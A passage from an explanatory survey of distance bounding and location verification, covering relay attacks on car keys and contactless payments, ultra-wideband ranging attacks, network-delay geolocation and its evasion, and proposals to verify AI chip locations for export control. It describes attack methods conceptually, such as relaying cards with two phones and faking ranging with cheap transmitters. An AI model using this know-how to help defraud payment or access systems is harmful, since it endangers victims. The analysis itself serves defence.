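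Its security proof was still flawed, because it assumed only that the function generating the rows was pseudorandom. Boureanu and colleagues constructed a function that is pseudorandom by the usual definition but outputs two copies of the key whenever the prover's nonce equals the key. If a dishonest prover chooses that nonce, all three answers are the same, so it can respond before the challenges arrive. Nobody would choose such a function in practice, but its existence shows that pseudorandomness alone does not guarantee the protocol's security. Hancke and Kuhn's protocol is vulnerable to the same kind of attack.

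Hancke noticed that tolerating noise creates another weakness. If the verifier accepts any τ correct rounds out of n, the prover can give its accomplice full answers for exactly τ rounds and keep the remaining key bits to itself.

Boureanu and colleagues responded with a protocol called SKI. The verifier chooses the rows and sends them masked, so the prover cannot rig them. The third answer uses the same bit of information about the key in every round, so an accomplice who can answer most rounds learns that bit. They prove that SKI resists all the frauds above if the pseudorandom function satisfies a stronger requirement than usual and noise spoils fewer than a sixth of the rounds.

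The table gives the success probabilities Boureanu and colleagues report for the best known attacks when the verifier tolerates no errors. The Swiss-Knife protocol authenticates the received challenges at the end, much as Brands and Chaum's protocol does. The letter v stands for the number of key bits that a helping prover withholds.

| Protocol | Distance fraud | Mafia fraud | Terrorist fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
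| Brands and Chaum | (1/2)ⁿ | (1/2)ⁿ | 1 |
| Hancke and Kuhn | (3/4)ⁿ | (3/4)ⁿ | 1 |
| Reid and colleagues | (3/4)ⁿ | 1 | (3/4)ᵛ |
| Swiss-Knife | (3/4)ⁿ | (1/2)ⁿ | (3/4)ᵛ |
| SKI | (3/4)ⁿ | (2/3)ⁿ | (5/6)ⁿ |

In the same comparison, the best attacks on Bussard and Bagga's protocol always succeed, both for distance fraud and for terrorist fraud, which it was designed to prevent.

Even SKI's guarantee against helpers is limited. Each session of help reveals about one bit of information about the key, so an accomplice needs roughly as many sessions as the key has bits before it can pass without the prover's help. That may deter a prover who would have to help regularly, but it does little to stop one who wants to cheat once or doesn't care what happens to the key afterwards.

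Keeping the key in a chip that will not release it even to its owner can help. The owner can then only relay messages to the chip, so the attack becomes ordinary mafia fraud. The guarantee depends on how well the chip resists tampering. *SoK*, a survey of attacks on payment cards by Hofmeier, Basin and colleagues (2025), describes extracting keys from such chips as an active research area, in which manufacturers keep adding countermeasures and researchers keep finding new attacks.

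### Why nanoseconds matter

A cheap token may need several milliseconds to compute a pseudorandom function, and a verifier that allowed for this time could miss the delay added by a relay. Hancke and Kuhn's token therefore does all its cryptography before the timed rounds. In each round it only looks up one of two stored bits, which takes a few steps of simple circuitry and does not depend on a clock that an attacker could speed up.

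The radio link adds delays of its own. Hancke and Kuhn point out that ordinary software receives a message only after lower layers have synchronised, decoded, checked and perhaps retransmitted it, so the software cannot time its arrival precisely. Bandwidth also limits precision, because a channel of bandwidth b can separate distances of roughly c/b. Standard contactless cards have a data bandwidth of about 300 kHz, which gives a resolution of about a kilometre. This is too coarse for a door lock, so Hancke and Kuhn proposed ultra-wideband radio, which uses very short pulses and can resolve distances down to centimetres.

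A slow signal also lets an attacker gain time inside a single bit. Suppose each bit lasts one microsecond and an honest receiver reads it at the end, so the verifier subtracts two microseconds from the round trip, one for the challenge and one for the response. A dishonest prover with a better receiver may recognise the challenge after a tenth of a microsecond. It can also start its response before it has worked out the answer, using a signal that takes on the right value only in the last tenth of a microsecond. Researchers call this "early detect, late commit". It saves 0.9 microseconds on each bit, 1.8 in total, which is enough for the prover to appear 270 metres closer than it is without sending anything faster than light.

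Clulow and colleagues warned in 2006 that channels not built for minimal delay leave distance bounding open to attack in this way. Hancke (2010) added that the delays of conventional channels can hide an attack, and designed a short-range channel for exchanging single bits with as little delay as possible. The remedy is to make each bit too short for an attacker to gain any useful time within it.

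### Payment cards

*Relay attacks on card payment* (Drimer and Murdoch, 2007) reports a relay attack carried out on Chip and PIN, the live British card system. The system had been in full use since 2006, and banks had made strong claims about its security. Drimer and Murdoch also built a defence based on Hancke and Kuhn's protocol. The defence limited the distance between card and terminal to a few metres or less. It did not need a fast clock on the card, so cost was not an obvious obstacle.

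Contactless payment made relays easier, because an attacker no longer has to get the victim's card into a rigged terminal. Two ordinary Android phones are enough, one held near the victim's card and the other at the shop's reader. Hofmeier and colleagues treat the relay as a building block for most of the attacks they survey, including some that bypass the PIN check on large purchases. These cards follow the EMV standard, which is named after Europay, Mastercard and Visa and used by 12.8 billion cards.

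Mastercard's specification contains a Relay Resistance Protocol, in which the card and terminal exchange nonces and timing data that the card then signs. *Unlinkability of an Improved Key Agreement Protocol for EMV 2nd Gen Payments* (2021) notes that Chothia, de Ruiter and Smyth formally verified it. Visa has also proposed a protocol. But in April 2025 Hofmeier and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, neither was yet available in cards or terminals. They also report that a 2022 study of card relay protection by Radu and colleagues demonstrated that these protocols were ineffective. Both findings about Mastercard's protocol can be true, because a formal proof assumes that the terminal can tell a relayed reply from a direct one by its timing, and real cards answer with varying delays.

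Radu and colleagues also attacked Apple Pay used with a Visa card. Phones can pay at some public transport gates without being unlocked, and the gates send a fixed sequence of bytes that identifies them. By recording and replaying that sequence, and relaying the rest of the exchange, the researchers could take payments from a locked iPhone. Large phone payments normally require the owner's fingerprint or face, which compensates for the missing proof of distance, but this attack bypassed that check.

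### Ultra-wideband chips

Phone and car manufacturers adopted ultra-wideband radio partly to stop relays. Most of these chips follow a 2020 standard, IEEE 802.15.4z. Two devices that share a 128-bit key generate a fresh sequence of 4,096 pulses for every message, and each measures when the other's sequence arrives. A pulse lasts about two nanoseconds, so an attacker who copied pulses early would gain less than 60 cm.

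The calculation subtracts the time that the responding device reports it took to reply. A dishonest device could overstate that time to appear closer. Ultra-wideband ranging of this kind therefore protects against outsiders, but assumes that the car and the key are honest.

*Ghost Peak* (Leu, Camurati and colleagues, 2021) showed that outsiders could defeat it as well. The attack targets how a receiver determines when a message arrived. In the common high-rate mode, the pulses are too weak and too closely spaced to read individually, so the receiver compares the whole incoming signal with the expected sequence and finds the moment of best match. Indoors, the strongest match often comes from a reflection off a wall, while the direct signal arrives earlier and fainter. The receiver therefore searches backwards from the strongest match for a weaker, earlier one. A search that is too strict misses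 genuine direct signals, while a lax one sometimes mistakes noise for them.

The researchers generated the noise with a $65 device that listened for the first message of an exchange and then transmitted over a later one. It sent the opening part of its packet at low power, so that the receiver would not treat it as a new message, and then sent a random sequence at high power. The device worked without knowing the secret sequence, because the receiver occasionally mistook part of the noise for an early copy of the real signal.

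Researchers tested Apple's U1 chip in iPhones, AirTags and HomePods, and also tested it with chips from NXP and Qorvo. The two devices being measured were 5 to 15 metres apart, with an attacking device about 30 cm from one or both of them. The attack made 2 to 4% of the measurements too short, by up to about 12 metres, so a device 12 metres away sometimes appeared to be at zero distance. Without the attack, the usual error was 10 to 20 cm. The attacker could not choose the size of the reduction, but a thief needs only one measurement below the threshold.

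Leu and colleagues say that a building's entry system should accept a false measurement no more than once in about a million tries (2²⁰), and a mobile payment system no more than once in about 280 trillion (2⁴⁸). A 4% success rate, or one in 25, is far above both limits. Apple's software discards readings more than a metre from the median of the last 11, but it did not apply this filter when the phone was working with other companies' devices. The researchers did not break into a car, and they could test only the settings the chips make public, so a manufacturer may have used stricter ones.

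The industry's response focused on the receiver, which the standard leaves largely unspecified. *UWB Secure Ranging* (Mandyam, Luo and Perraud, 2022), written for the FiRa Consortium, an industry group, discussed what a secure receiver must do and how the group would certify products. *Secure Ranging with IEEE 802.15.4z HRP UWB*, by Luo, Kalkanli and colleagues at Apple (2023), analysed the weaknesses of the receivers in earlier studies, described a reference receiver and proved that ranging with it is secure. If they are right, *Ghost Peak* exposed weaknesses in the receivers rather than in the signal, and new chips can be secure without a new standard.

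In *Time for Change*, another team attacked the way ranging devices correct for their clocks. No two devices' clocks run at exactly the same rate, so a ranging device has to estimate the difference and correct for it. An attacker who distorts the estimate also distorts the correction. If the reply takes one millisecond and the estimate is wrong by 20 parts per million, the time is wrong by 20 nanoseconds and the distance by 3 metres. The researchers reduced a measured distance from 10 metres to zero on commercial chips. They also calculated that a related attack could take off more than 90 metres under the successor standard, IEEE 802.15.4ab, which was then still a draft, and they proposed a countermeasure.

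A car that measures distance correctly can still be fooled if it mishandles missing measurements. *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security* (2025), a study of methods for finding security risks in vehicles, describes a more recent test of a model that unlocks by Bluetooth and checks the key's distance by ultra-wideband. The testers jammed the ultra-wideband signal while the owner was still beside the car. When measurements failed for a while, the car kept using the last distance it had. After the owner left, the testers relayed the Bluetooth signal, and the doors opened. A more secure receiver would not have prevented this, because the testers did not need to falsify any measurements. The car should have refused to unlock when a measurement was missing.

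Wi-Fi now has secure ranging too, under the IEEE 802.11az and 802.11bk standards, but *Secure Wi-Fi Ranging Today* (2026) found familiar problems. Secure ranging depends on sequences that are fresh and unpredictable for every measurement, yet some permitted configurations use known keys, repeat a counter or switch the secure sequences off. An attacker can then predict the signal and transmit it early, which makes it much more practical to make the measured distance shorter. The standard suggests watching for the interference these attacks cause, but according to the study, there are still few practical ways to do so reliably.

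### What the attackers had to break

None of these attackers sent information faster than light. The relay attacks on car keys and bank cards worked because the systems didn't time replies closely enough to detect the added delay. The helpful prover's accomplice was as close as the timing indicated, but the verifier was wrong about who was answering. In the *Ghost Peak* attack, the genuine signal arrived on time, but the receiver mistook the attacker's signal for it.

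Engineers can fix most of these faults once they are found, but buyers have little way to check whether they have been fixed. Every manufacturer whose chips Leu and colleagues tested kept its method of detecting a signal's arrival secret at the time. The proof by Luo and colleagues applies to a published reference design, and a driver cannot tell whether the chip in a particular car follows it.

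## Can network delay show where a computer is?

Websites, cloud customers and governments often want to know where a computer is, and its owner may want to mislead them. A streaming company may hold the rights to a film in only one country. A hospital may have to keep patient records within national borders. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp et al., 2025) suggests that AI chips could report their location so that exporters can show the chips haven't been smuggled.

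To locate a visitor, most websites look up the visitor's IP address (their computer's number on the internet) in a commercial database. These databases contain many errors, and a visitor can hide their location by connecting through a server in another country. Timing the computer's replies gives evidence that doesn't depend on anybody's records, but a reply over the internet nearly always takes much longer than light would need to travel the same distance.

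### Why replies are late

*Internet Location Verification* (Abdou, 2015) divides network delay into four parts. Propagation is the time the signal spends travelling. Transmission is the time a machine needs to put all the bits of a message onto the line. Queueing is the wait at busy routers, which pass traffic between networks, and processing is the time each router takes to handle the message. Transmission alone can matter on a slow line. A full-sized packet of 1,500 bytes takes 1.2 milliseconds to send at 10 megabits per second, long enough for light to travel 240 km in fibre.

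Signals also take longer than they would on a straight route, because cables rarely run straight. *How to Catch when Proxies Lie* (Weinberg, Cho et al., 2018) points out that companies lay cables where it is practical and choose routes for capacity, not speed, so a detour can add thousands of kilometres. In the measurements in *BFT-PoLoc* (Sheng, Sevani et al., 2024), a delay of 30 milliseconds could mean a distance of 400 km or 1,500 km. With a straight fibre, the same delay would allow about 3,000 km.

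Repeating the measurement removes some of the excess delay. Queueing delay varies between messages, so a landmark typically sends 10 to 20 messages and keeps only the fastest round trip, which gives the tightest bound. Repetition doesn't remove the delay from a detour that every message takes.

### From delays to a region on the map

The standard way to turn these times into a location is constraint-based geolocation, which Gueye and colleagues introduced in 2004. It works as follows:

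1. The landmarks measure round-trip times to each other. Since they know their own positions, each can plot delay against distance.
2. Each landmark draws a straight line just below all its points, as close to them as possible. The line represents the fastest traffic that the landmark has seen.
3. Each landmark measures its smallest round-trip time r to the target and uses its line to convert r into a maximum distance. If the line is r = a + b·d, the maximum distance is (r − a)/b.
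4. Each maximum distance gives a disk around a landmark, and the target should be where all the disks overlap.
5. If the user wants a single point, the method returns the centre of the overlap.

Weinberg and colleagues give the example of a computer within 500 km of Bourges in France, 500 km of Cromer in England and 800 km of Randers in Denmark. These three areas overlap roughly in Belgium.

In early tests the method was fairly accurate. *Dude, where's that IP?* (Gill, Ganjali and colleagues, 2010) collects the published figures. The average error was 78 km in Europe, where the overlap covered about 10,000 square kilometres, and 182 km in the United States, where it covered about 100,000. Octant, which also locates the routers along the way, had a median error of 35 to 40 km.

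Ordinary computers are harder to locate. In *Reactive Constraint-Based Geolocation of Internet Hosts*, Ye, Ryan and colleagues (2026) set up 42 servers in 29 countries and waited for machines that scan the internet to contact them. Each time, the server answered and timed the scanner's next message. For scanners that contacted only three or four of the servers, the region where the scanner could be had a median size equal to a disk with a radius of 7,442 km, which is most of a hemisphere. For those that contacted at least 20, the radius was 427 km.

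### Physical speeds and fitted speeds

Step 2 above treats the fastest traffic seen so far as the fastest possible. A verifier could instead use a physical speed limit, which would give larger disks.

In the study by Weinberg and colleagues, one landmark's fitted line was equivalent to about 47 km for each millisecond of round trip, less than half of what fibre allows. A common rule comes from Katz-Bassett and colleagues, who found in 2006 that traffic almost never covers the direct distance between two computers at more than 4/9 of c. Ye and colleagues report that this held for all but 0.04% of the measured paths.

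| Assumed top speed | Distance per millisecond of round trip | Disk radius for a 20-millisecond reply |
|---|---|---|
| c | 150 km | 3,000 km |
| 2/3 c (fibre) | 100 km | 2,000 km |
| 4/9 c (past measurements) | 67 km | 1,330 km |
| One landmark's fitted line | 47 km | 940 km |

The disk at c has about five times the area of the disk at 4/9 of c. Sheng and colleagues measured the practical effect of such differences using 450 computers in the United States whose stated locations were true. They could confirm 95% of the locations to within 1,000 km with a curve fitted to past measurements, about 85% with the straight line of constraint-based geolocation, and 67% with the speed of light in fibre. The share would have been lower still at the full speed of light.

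The smaller disks may exclude the true location. If the network around a landmark is congested when its line is fitted, traffic may later travel faster than the line allows. Weinberg and colleagues tested four methods on 190 computers whose owners had reported their locations. The region given by constraint-based geolocation included the true location for 90% of them. Two of the other methods, which were more elaborate and assumed a minimum as well as a maximum distance for each delay, missed the true location for about half. The fourth, Spotter, was wrong by more than 10,000 km for half of the computers.

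Sometimes a wrong fit is obvious because the disks have no point in common. This happened to 11% of the scanners for which Ye and colleagues had enough measurements. The share rose from 7% with three or four servers to 36% with 20 or more, since more disks mean more chances for one to be too small. An overlap in the wrong place is more dangerous, because nothing in the result reveals the mistake.

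Ye and colleagues used a fitted line to estimate positions but two-thirds of the speed of light to prove a database wrong. They also added a margin of 50 to 300 km for uncertainty about their own servers' positions. Of the 113,655 addresses they tested, at least one of two leading databases had placed 6,852 (6%) in physically impossible locations. They conclude that their method is more useful for refuting claimed locations than for finding the true ones.

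### What if the attacker has a better path?

A rule that holds for 99.96% of paths is safe for a computer chosen at random, but an attacker can choose the path. For example, a company might own a network with an entry point next to the landmark. The challenge would then leave the public internet after a few kilometres and travel the rest of the way over the company's own link, without detours or queues.

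A straight run of ordinary fibre is enough to defeat the 4/9 rule. It even slightly beats 2/3 of c, because light in standard fibre travels at about 68% of its speed in a vacuum. Other links are much faster:

- **Microwave towers.** Radio waves in air travel at more than 99.9% of c. Trading firms use chains of towers between Chicago and New Jersey, nearly 1,200 km apart, where a round trip takes about 8 milliseconds. The fastest conventional fibre route takes about 13.
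- **Hollow-core fibre.** Light in these fibres travels mostly through air or another gas, at about 99.7% of c. High losses used to limit them to short distances. In 2025 researchers at the University of Southampton and Microsoft reported a hollow-core fibre that loses less than 0.1 decibels per kilometre, which is better than ordinary glass. Microsoft had already announced plans to install 15,000 km of hollow-core fibre in its cloud network.
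- **Laser links between satellites.** Light between satellites travels at c, but the signal first has to go up and later come down again. For satellites 550 km high, the total path beats a perfectly straight fibre once the two ends are more than about 2,700 km apart. Thousands of SpaceX's Starlink satellites carry such lasers.

The next table shows what a verifier would calculate for a device that is really 1,000 km away and answers instantly over a straight link.

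| Link | Round trip | Bound at 4/9 c | Bound at 2/3 c | Bound at c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fibre | 9.8 ms | 652 km | 979 km | 1,468 km |
| Hollow-core fibre | 6.7 ms | 446 km | 669 km | 1,003 km |
| Microwave | 6.7 ms | 445 km | 667 km | 1,000 km |

The bounds at 4/9 of c are too small for all three links, and those at 2/3 of c are far too small for the two fast ones. A satellite path also makes these bounds too small over long distances. If the device is 10,000 km away, the signal travels about 12,000 km each way and returns after 80 milliseconds, so the bound at 2/3 of c would put the device within 8,000 km. Only the bounds at c are never too small, because each of these links is slower than light in a vacuum or takes a longer path.

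Microwave links carry much less data than fibre, but this hardly limits the attacker, because only the timed messages have to be fast, and they are tiny. Everything else can go over ordinary cables.

A verifier who expects this kind of attacker therefore has to use c and put landmarks closer to the devices. To prove that a device is less than 500 km from a landmark, the verifier must get a reply within 3.3 milliseconds, compared with 5 under the fibre rule. An honest device 200 km away whose traffic moves at 4/9 of c replies after 3 milliseconds and just passes. The same device 300 km away would fail, even though it is well within the 500 km limit.

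### Devices that manipulate the delay

An attacker without a fast link can still delay answers. Gill and colleagues tested how well an attacker can fake a location this way. They used 50 research computers, almost all in the United States. Each served as the target while the other 49 served as landmarks. The simulated attacker knew where the landmarks were and delayed the target's answers to some of them to make it appear to be at one of 50 false locations. The researchers ran the resulting 2,500 attempts through a simulation of constraint-based geolocation.

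The attack was imprecise. When the target faked a position elsewhere in North America, the calculated position was typically 1,143 km from the intended one, a large error given that half of the attempted moves were shorter than 1,379 km. Having the landmarks' fitted lines reduced the typical error to 671 km. Targets in Canada could still appear to be in the United States in 65% of attempts, or 89% with the lines. When targets faked a position outside North America, the calculated position was always at least 4,947 km from the intended one.

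Delay also makes the disks larger, so the attack enlarges their overlap, often by orders of magnitude. Gill and colleagues suggested rejecting any result whose region is larger than a million square kilometres. This would catch 64% of attempts by targets that didn't know the lines and 83% of attempts by those that did. But 74% of attempts to move less than 1,000 km would go unnoticed.

The attack succeeds only because the method reports the centre of the region. Late answers can't mislead a verifier that uses a physical speed limit and checks whether the *whole* region lies in the permitted country, though this verifier will often fail to reach a verdict.

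Methods that also locate the routers along the way are more accurate for honest targets but turned out to be easier to fool, because the extra accuracy comes from information that an attacker can supply. An attacker who runs a large network can invent routers inside it and report any delays between them. Gill and colleagues argue that, with three or more widely separated entry points, such an attacker could in theory make the target appear to be anywhere on Earth.

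Gill and colleagues had assumed that a target can't shorten delays. Abdou showed that it sometimes can, because common tools such as ping don't protect the integrity of their measurements. An adversary that could both lengthen and shorten delays could choose its apparent location accurately. The distance bound still holds when the challenge is unpredictable, but an ordinary ping doesn't guarantee that.

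Abdou's own system, Client Presence Verification, checks a claimed location with three verifiers that form a triangle around it. Each verifier estimates the delay to the device and the delay back separately and uses the smaller of the two, because traffic often takes a worse route in one direction. The system uses the distances estimated from these delays to calculate the areas of three smaller triangles, each formed by the device and two of the verifiers. These areas add up to the area of the large triangle if the device is inside it, and to more if the device is outside.

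The system can still fail if a machine inside the triangle answers for a device elsewhere. Abdou worried that commercial services would offer such machines, and proposed making every device solve computational puzzles during the check, so that one machine could answer for only a limited number of customers. That could make the business unprofitable, but it wouldn't stop a single adversary with their own machine inside the triangle.

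There is also a dispute about whether the experiments show that the system works. Abdou ran them on PlanetLab, a network of shared research computers that Gill and colleagues also used. In a comment on Schneier on Security's *Determining Physical Location on the Internet* (2016), the measurement researcher Joel Sommers called the method of testing "completely unsound". He said that PlanetLab computers were known to measure delays poorly, particularly in the weeks before a big conference deadline, which is when these measurements took place. Weinberg and colleagues say that academic networks also tend to have better connections than the rest of the internet, which may make a method look too good. The accuracy figures from PlanetLab may therefore not carry over to ordinary computers.

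### Servers that are not where the seller says

Weinberg and colleagues used delay measurements to check where the servers of virtual private network (VPN) companies are. These companies forward their customers' traffic through servers in other countries, and they have a motive to mislead customers about the locations. According to Carnegie Mellon University, Weinberg had been using a VPN to study censorship when he noticed that he could visit gambling websites through a server that was supposedly in Saudi Arabia but was actually in Germany.

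The team then tested 2,269 servers from seven companies, which claimed to cover 222 countries and territories. They improved constraint-based geolocation by calculating two disks for each landmark, one from its fitted line and one from the speed of light in fibre. They found the region where as many of the larger disks as possible overlapped, then discarded every smaller disk that didn't touch it. In a second test on the 190 computers with known locations, the region predicted by the new method always included the true location.

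They found that 638 of the servers were definitely not in the advertised country, including 401 that were not on the right continent. For another 989, the advertised country was credible. The remaining 642 were uncertain, because the region where each server could be covered the advertised country and at least one other. The false claims were mostly for countries where it is hard to rent a server, and the servers were actually in places like the Czech Republic, Germany and the Netherlands.

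These companies exaggerated in their advertisements and probably didn't expect anybody to time their servers. A company that expected it might have disguised its servers' locations better. About 90% of the servers ignored pings, so the researchers sent their measurements through each server from a computer in Frankfurt and subtracted the time for the leg between Frankfurt and the server. They estimated this time by having the Frankfurt computer contact itself through the server and taking about half of the result. If a server had delayed these messages more than the others, the researchers would have subtracted too much, and the disks they drew to show where the server could be would have been too small.

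### Landmarks that lie

All these studies rely on trusted landmarks. Some networks, such as blockchains that reward members for running computers in particular places, have no one whom everyone trusts. *VerLoc* (Kohls and Diaz, 2021) describes a system designed for such networks. Randomly chosen pairs of members measure the network delay between them, although some members lie about their location and manipulate the measurements.

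In Sheng and colleagues' system, the verifier decides in advance what share of dishonest landmarks to tolerate. If there are ten landmarks and up to three may be lying, a place remains possible as long as at least seven disks cover it. They prove that a dishonest device then can't be further from its claimed location than the system calculates. The proof assumes that fewer landmarks lie than the verifier allowed for, and that an honest landmark never underestimates a distance. Since the landmarks estimate distance using fitted curves, a device with a private fast link could make them underestimate it even if no landmark is dishonest.

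Researchers tested the system with 206 computers in Mexico, Canada, Puerto Rico and Cuba that reported false locations in the mainland United States. Rejecting every device whose possible location error exceeded 1,000 km caught all of them. It also rejected 5% of the devices that really were in the United States when the system used 450 landmarks, 15% with 37 and 20% with 22. Raising the limit to 1,500 km reduced the false rejections to 2% but let through a tenth of the devices reporting false locations. Researchers also tried to disguise eight devices in Europe and South America by using VPN servers in the United States, but this only lengthened the devices' delays and made them easier to catch.

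Sheng and colleagues report that the system misjudged 12% of the devices when 2% of the landmarks were dishonest. None of the dishonest machines in their experiments had a faster path than the public internet offers. The researchers all worked for Witness Chain, a company that builds location checks for blockchains, so an independent test would be useful.

### Where is the data?

Cloud customers usually care more about where their data is than where the server is, and a nearby server may be fetching the data from abroad. Proofs of data location therefore make the timed reply depend on the data. The verifier picks random blocks of a file, and the server has to return them within a time limit. The customer has already used a secret key to calculate a tag for each block and attached it, so the verifier can recognise the right blocks without keeping the whole file.

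If the server stores only part of the file nearby, it will soon answer a request late. With 99% of the blocks nearby, its chance of answering all of 500 random requests on time is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%.

Storage also adds delay. A spinning hard disk needs roughly 10 milliseconds to find a block, while a solid-state drive needs about a tenth of a millisecond. If a verifier subtracts 10 milliseconds to allow for a slow disk, a provider with fast drives could keep the data almost 1,500 km farther away without being detected. If the verifier subtracts nothing, it may be unable to tell whether the data is in France or Poland.

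GoAT, a 2021 scheme by Maram and colleagues, lets a storage provider produce evidence of a file's location that others can check later. The provider asks a trusted server for a signed timestamp, which determines which blocks of the file it has to read, and then gets the server to timestamp its answer. The time between the two timestamps limits how far the file can be from that server.

All of these schemes show only that one copy of the data is near. That is enough for some customers, such as somebody who pays for copies on three continents so that no single disaster can destroy them all, and who can test each copy. But privacy laws and contracts often require that data stay in a country, and a quick answer from Frankfurt can't prove that there isn't another copy in Virginia.

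Gill and colleagues ran into this problem when they considered how to locate a virtual machine, a simulated computer that a cloud provider can move between data centres. They suggested putting a secret key inside it so that only that virtual machine could answer the landmarks. The provider could then cheat by leaving a copy at the promised location, but Gill and colleagues thought this impractical because the provider's aim was to avoid running the machine there. That is a good argument if the provider wants to save money, but not if the provider, or a disloyal employee, wants an extra copy to sell or study.

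A customer can limit the harm from a foreign copy of their data by encrypting the data and keeping the key at home, since the copy is useless without the key. But the key is also data, and timing can't show that nobody has copied it. A chip that never releases its key is easier to check because only that one chip has to be found, but its location doesn't show where its data has gone.

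## Can network delay show where an AI chip is?

The United States has restricted exports of its most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but many still get there. Most of these chips are graphics processing units (GPUs) designed by Nvidia. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the usual smuggling route, in which a shell company in a country such as Malaysia buys the chips legally, relabels them, ships them on and then disappears. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that smugglers took about 100,000 controlled chips to China in 2024. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) says the figure could be anywhere from tens of thousands to a million, depending on the assumptions.

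The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that enforces the restrictions, has no reliable way to track a chip after its first sale abroad. Network delay could help because modern AI chips contain a device key, a secret the chip can use to prove its identity. A landmark can then identify the chip that answered and use the delay to calculate the chip's maximum distance.

### How the check would work

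The best-known proposal is IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, which Brass and Aarne wrote in 2024 for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. In outline, a check has four steps:

1. A landmark sends the chip an unpredictable challenge and starts its clock.
2. The chip signs the challenge with its device key and sends back the result, which is a simple form of attestation.
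3. The landmark records the round-trip time and checks that the signature belongs to the right chip.
4. The landmark calculates the distance bound from the round-trip time and the assumed signal speed.

Brass and Aarne mostly describe a one-way measurement, in which the chip timestamps its message when sending it. The verifier would then have to trust a clock that the chip's owner controls. They add that the landmark's own clock should be enough, and timing the round trip is the safer choice.

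They expect chip designers to be able to add the function with a firmware update, because Nvidia's chips, and probably AMD's, already contain suitable security modules. A rudimentary version already exists for Nvidia's H100 chip and, according to Transformer, used ordinary servers from Google's cloud.

A dishonest owner might want a chip in China to appear to be in Singapore. As long as the device key stays inside the chip, only the chip can answer the challenge, so the challenge has to travel to China and the answer has to travel back. Relaying the messages can't make the round trip take less time than light would need to cover the distance.

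IAPS rejected satellite positioning, although GPS can be accurate to about three metres. Civilian GPS signals are unencrypted, and researchers have faked them with about $200 of equipment. In 2013 a University of Texas team used false signals to steer an $80 million yacht off course, and the ship's instruments detected nothing. Receivers that resist false signals need extra antennas or sensors, which would be hard to fit on a chip, and the encrypted signals are reserved for military use. GPS signals are also too weak to get through the walls of many data centres.

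Europe's Galileo satellites now authenticate some of their signals. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that signals like these could complement delay measurements near borders, where the verifier needs more accuracy. The chip's owner would have to install an antenna. The system might also need a secure clock near the chip, because an attacker can record a genuine signal and play it back later.

### Outside China, or at a given address

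Export officials might want to know whether a chip is outside every forbidden country, or whether it is at the address where its owner registered it. The first question is much easier to answer, because it takes only a single fast reply from anywhere far enough from the forbidden territory.

Brass and Aarne illustrate this with two imaginary chips bought by a Japanese company. The company installs one in Tokyo and illegally resells the other to a Chinese company, which installs it in Shanghai. The nearest landmark is in Osaka. Real measurements between data centres gave an average one-way time of 4.665 milliseconds from Tokyo to Osaka. At 200 km per millisecond, roughly the speed of light in fibre, the Tokyo chip is within 933 km of Osaka, and they conclude that it can't plausibly be in China. From Shanghai the average was 24.24 milliseconds, which allows a distance of 4,848 km. China is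 well within that radius, so the regulator can't rule out that the second chip is there and would investigate.

Clearing the Tokyo chip depends on assuming that the signal went through fibre. At the full speed of light, a signal can travel 1,399 km in 4.665 milliseconds, and Shanghai is about 1,360 km from Osaka. A chip in Shanghai with a nearly perfect link could have produced the same reply. A landmark in Tokyo would remove the doubt, since a chip in the same city can usually reply within a millisecond or two.

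The same calculation works for Singapore, a common destination for AI chips. The Chinese island of Hainan is about 2,000 km away. Light takes 13.3 milliseconds to travel there and back, and a signal in ordinary fibre takes about 20.

| Round trip to a Singapore landmark | Greatest distance at light speed | Greatest distance in fibre | Could the chip be in Hainan? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 ms | 750 km | 500 km | No |
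| 10 ms | 1,500 km | 1,000 km | No |
| 16 ms | 2,400 km | 1,600 km | Only with a link faster than fibre |
| 25 ms | 3,750 km | 2,500 km | Yes |

A reply in under about 13 milliseconds therefore excludes Hainan at any possible signal speed. Between 13 and 20 milliseconds, the verifier has to assume that the owner has no link faster than ordinary fibre, and the faster links described in the previous section make this a risky assumption. (China also has outposts on reefs only about 1,300 km from Singapore, but nobody is likely to hide a data centre there.)

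Chips that are where their owners say they are also have to reply within the limit. Suppose their traffic travels at 4/9 of the speed of light, the rule of thumb from past measurements. A chip in Kuala Lumpur, 300 km from Singapore, replies in 4.5 milliseconds and passes easily. A chip in Jakarta, about 900 km away, takes 13.5 milliseconds, which is slightly over the strict limit. One in Bangkok, about 1,400 km away, takes 21 milliseconds, which is over both limits. Thailand therefore needs its own landmark. Since Bangkok is only about 800 km from the Chinese border, a landmark there could show that a chip is outside China only if the reply came within about 5 milliseconds.

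The method may not work at all close to a border. IAPS gives the example of Gdansk in Poland, about 100 km from the Russian city of Kaliningrad. To rule out Kaliningrad even if signals travelled at the full speed of light, a landmark in Gdansk would need a reply within 0.67 milliseconds. Brass and Aarne applied this assumption to real measurements and found that it would often fail to clear chips fairly close to a landmark, perhaps in more than half of all cases. They therefore start with the slower speed of light in fibre, and would switch to the full speed if evasion through faster links became a serious problem.

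A chip in a permitted country can also fail the test. In Brass and Aarne's data, a round trip between Seoul and Shanghai took about 356 milliseconds, while one between Seoul and Bratislava took 349, although Bratislava is about nine times as far away. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that regulators treat a slow reply as a failure to rule out a restricted location. It would give regulators a reason to ask the owner for other evidence of where the chip is.

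The verifier needs far more precision to check the registered address. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a page by an advocacy group that supports tracking, says that delay can locate a chip within about 50 miles (80 km). At the speed of light, this requires a reply within 0.54 milliseconds, so a landmark has to be nearby and almost nothing can delay the reply. Even then, the disk would cover all of Singapore, so the owner could sell the chip to a forbidden customer across the street without changing the result.

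### Which part of the machine answers?

The round-trip time includes the time the chip takes to sign the challenge, and each millisecond of signing adds 150 km to the distance bound. If signing took 5 milliseconds and the network 1, the bound for a chip in Singapore would be 900 km from the landmark, which still excludes Hainan. If signing took 15 milliseconds, even a chip in the same room as the landmark would fail the strict test.

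Subtracting the usual signing time from the measured delay would be unsafe, because a chip that signed faster than usual would seem closer than it is. The chip could instead prepare secret response bits in advance, as in Hancke and Kuhn's protocol. Brass and Aarne leave the design of the cryptography to later work.

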